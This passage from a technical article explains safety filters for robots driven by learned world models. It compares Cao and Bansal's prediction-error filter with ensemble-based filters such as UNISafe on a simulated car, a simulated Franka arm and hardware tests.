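Suppose the next predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the safe policy takes over when the worst value within the radius is 0.15 or lower. After small errors, the radius might be 0.5 and the worst value 0.4, so the robot carries on. After larger errors, the radius might be 2 and the worst value 0.1, so the safe policy takes over. At the start of a run, before it has observed any errors, the filter uses the full radius $q_{\max}$.

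The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The radius grew, and the safe policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

The radius allows for an error in the next state only. The values of V inside it still come from the original world model, which assumes that the car will drive at its normal speed from then on. A large radius can partly make up for this, but nothing ensures that it is large enough. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, by contrast, the disturbance bound enters every future step of the calculation.

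Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their hardware tests and a run of 150 steps, the limit is that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56% of steps. The limit applies only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a changed mapping breaks that condition. They state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

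### Results on a simulated and a real arm

Cao and Bansal tested their filter in simulation on a Franka arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which were failures, and compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi. When the test conditions were not deliberately changed, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the others.

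They then deliberately made the model inaccurate by doubling or halving its time step, or by feeding it images that were two or four steps old. Their filter now had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because its ensemble flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the safe policy kept taking over and the arm stalled.

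The ensemble gave no warning on the slippery road and too many at the shelf. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's more complex movements and contacts make the ensemble's members more likely to disagree. With their own filter, more runs also went unfinished after the changes, because the task controller had never learned to resume after the safe policy pulled the arm back.

In the hardware tests, a Franka arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how well the filters prevented the failures.

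| Condition | Cao and Bansal's filter | UNISafe | LatentSafe and ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar movements | Many prevented | Many prevented | Many prevented |
| Arm suddenly jerks the tomato out of the dustpan | Many prevented | Many prevented | Few prevented |
| Images delayed by ten steps | Many prevented | At most half as many | At most half as many |

UNISafe's ensemble can recognise the sudden jerk as an unfamiliar action before the robot carries it out. When images are delayed, each image and action may look familiar, but the actions no longer have the effects the model predicts from the images. In the example Cao and Bansal show, the ensemble's score stayed below its threshold even though the prediction error was high throughout.

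In these tests, the arm followed a fixed recording, so UNISafe couldn't stall as it had in simulation, and the hardware results may overstate its performance in that respect. Cao and Bansal's filter, which searches for the worst value, took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. The arm moves in steps of 67 milliseconds, so this was fast enough.

### What each signal can detect

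| Situation | Predicted uncertainty | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar action that the model predicts wrongly | Can be high before the robot acts | Rises after the first wrong step |
| Changed mapping with familiar inputs | Stays low | Rises after the first wrong step |
| Unfamiliar situation that the model predicts correctly | Can be high and stop the robot needlessly | Stays low |
| Unfamiliar scene that the encoder maps to a familiar one | Can stay low | Can stay low |

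A warning after the first wrong step is soon enough only if there is still time to prevent irreversible damage. A car on a slippery road may have many steps left before it reaches an obstacle. But a single hard push can topple a Jenga tower, and the prediction error appears only when the blocks are already falling, so the warning has to come before the push.

The last row of the table follows from how these filters measure error. Fisac and colleagues compared their predictions with measurements from a motion-capture system. Cao and Bansal compare a predicted latent state with one that a learned encoder infers from the images and partly from the prediction itself. Hansen and Wang describe how such an encoder can fail. When shown a maze with a new layout, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but fill in the walls of a maze from the training data. If the transition model then predicts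 movement through that wrong maze, the predicted and inferred states can agree until the robot hits a wall that neither represents.

A filter could combine the two signals, as the framework of Fisac and colleagues does. In a world model, the ensemble could keep the robot away from unfamiliar actions while the measured error adjusts the safety margin for everything else. None of these experiments tested this combination, and it could share UNISafe's tendency to stall.

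The evidence for UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe comes mostly from one research group, since two of the three researchers behind UNISafe also developed LatentSafe. Cao and Bansal, who are outside that group, tested both filters and confirmed that UNISafe prevents failures caused by unfamiliar actions. But they retrained both filters and used them as baselines for their own. In the simulated arm test, they also gave all the filters the same intervention threshold, which may not suit them all equally well. Their own filter, published in September 2026, still needs a comparable test by another group.
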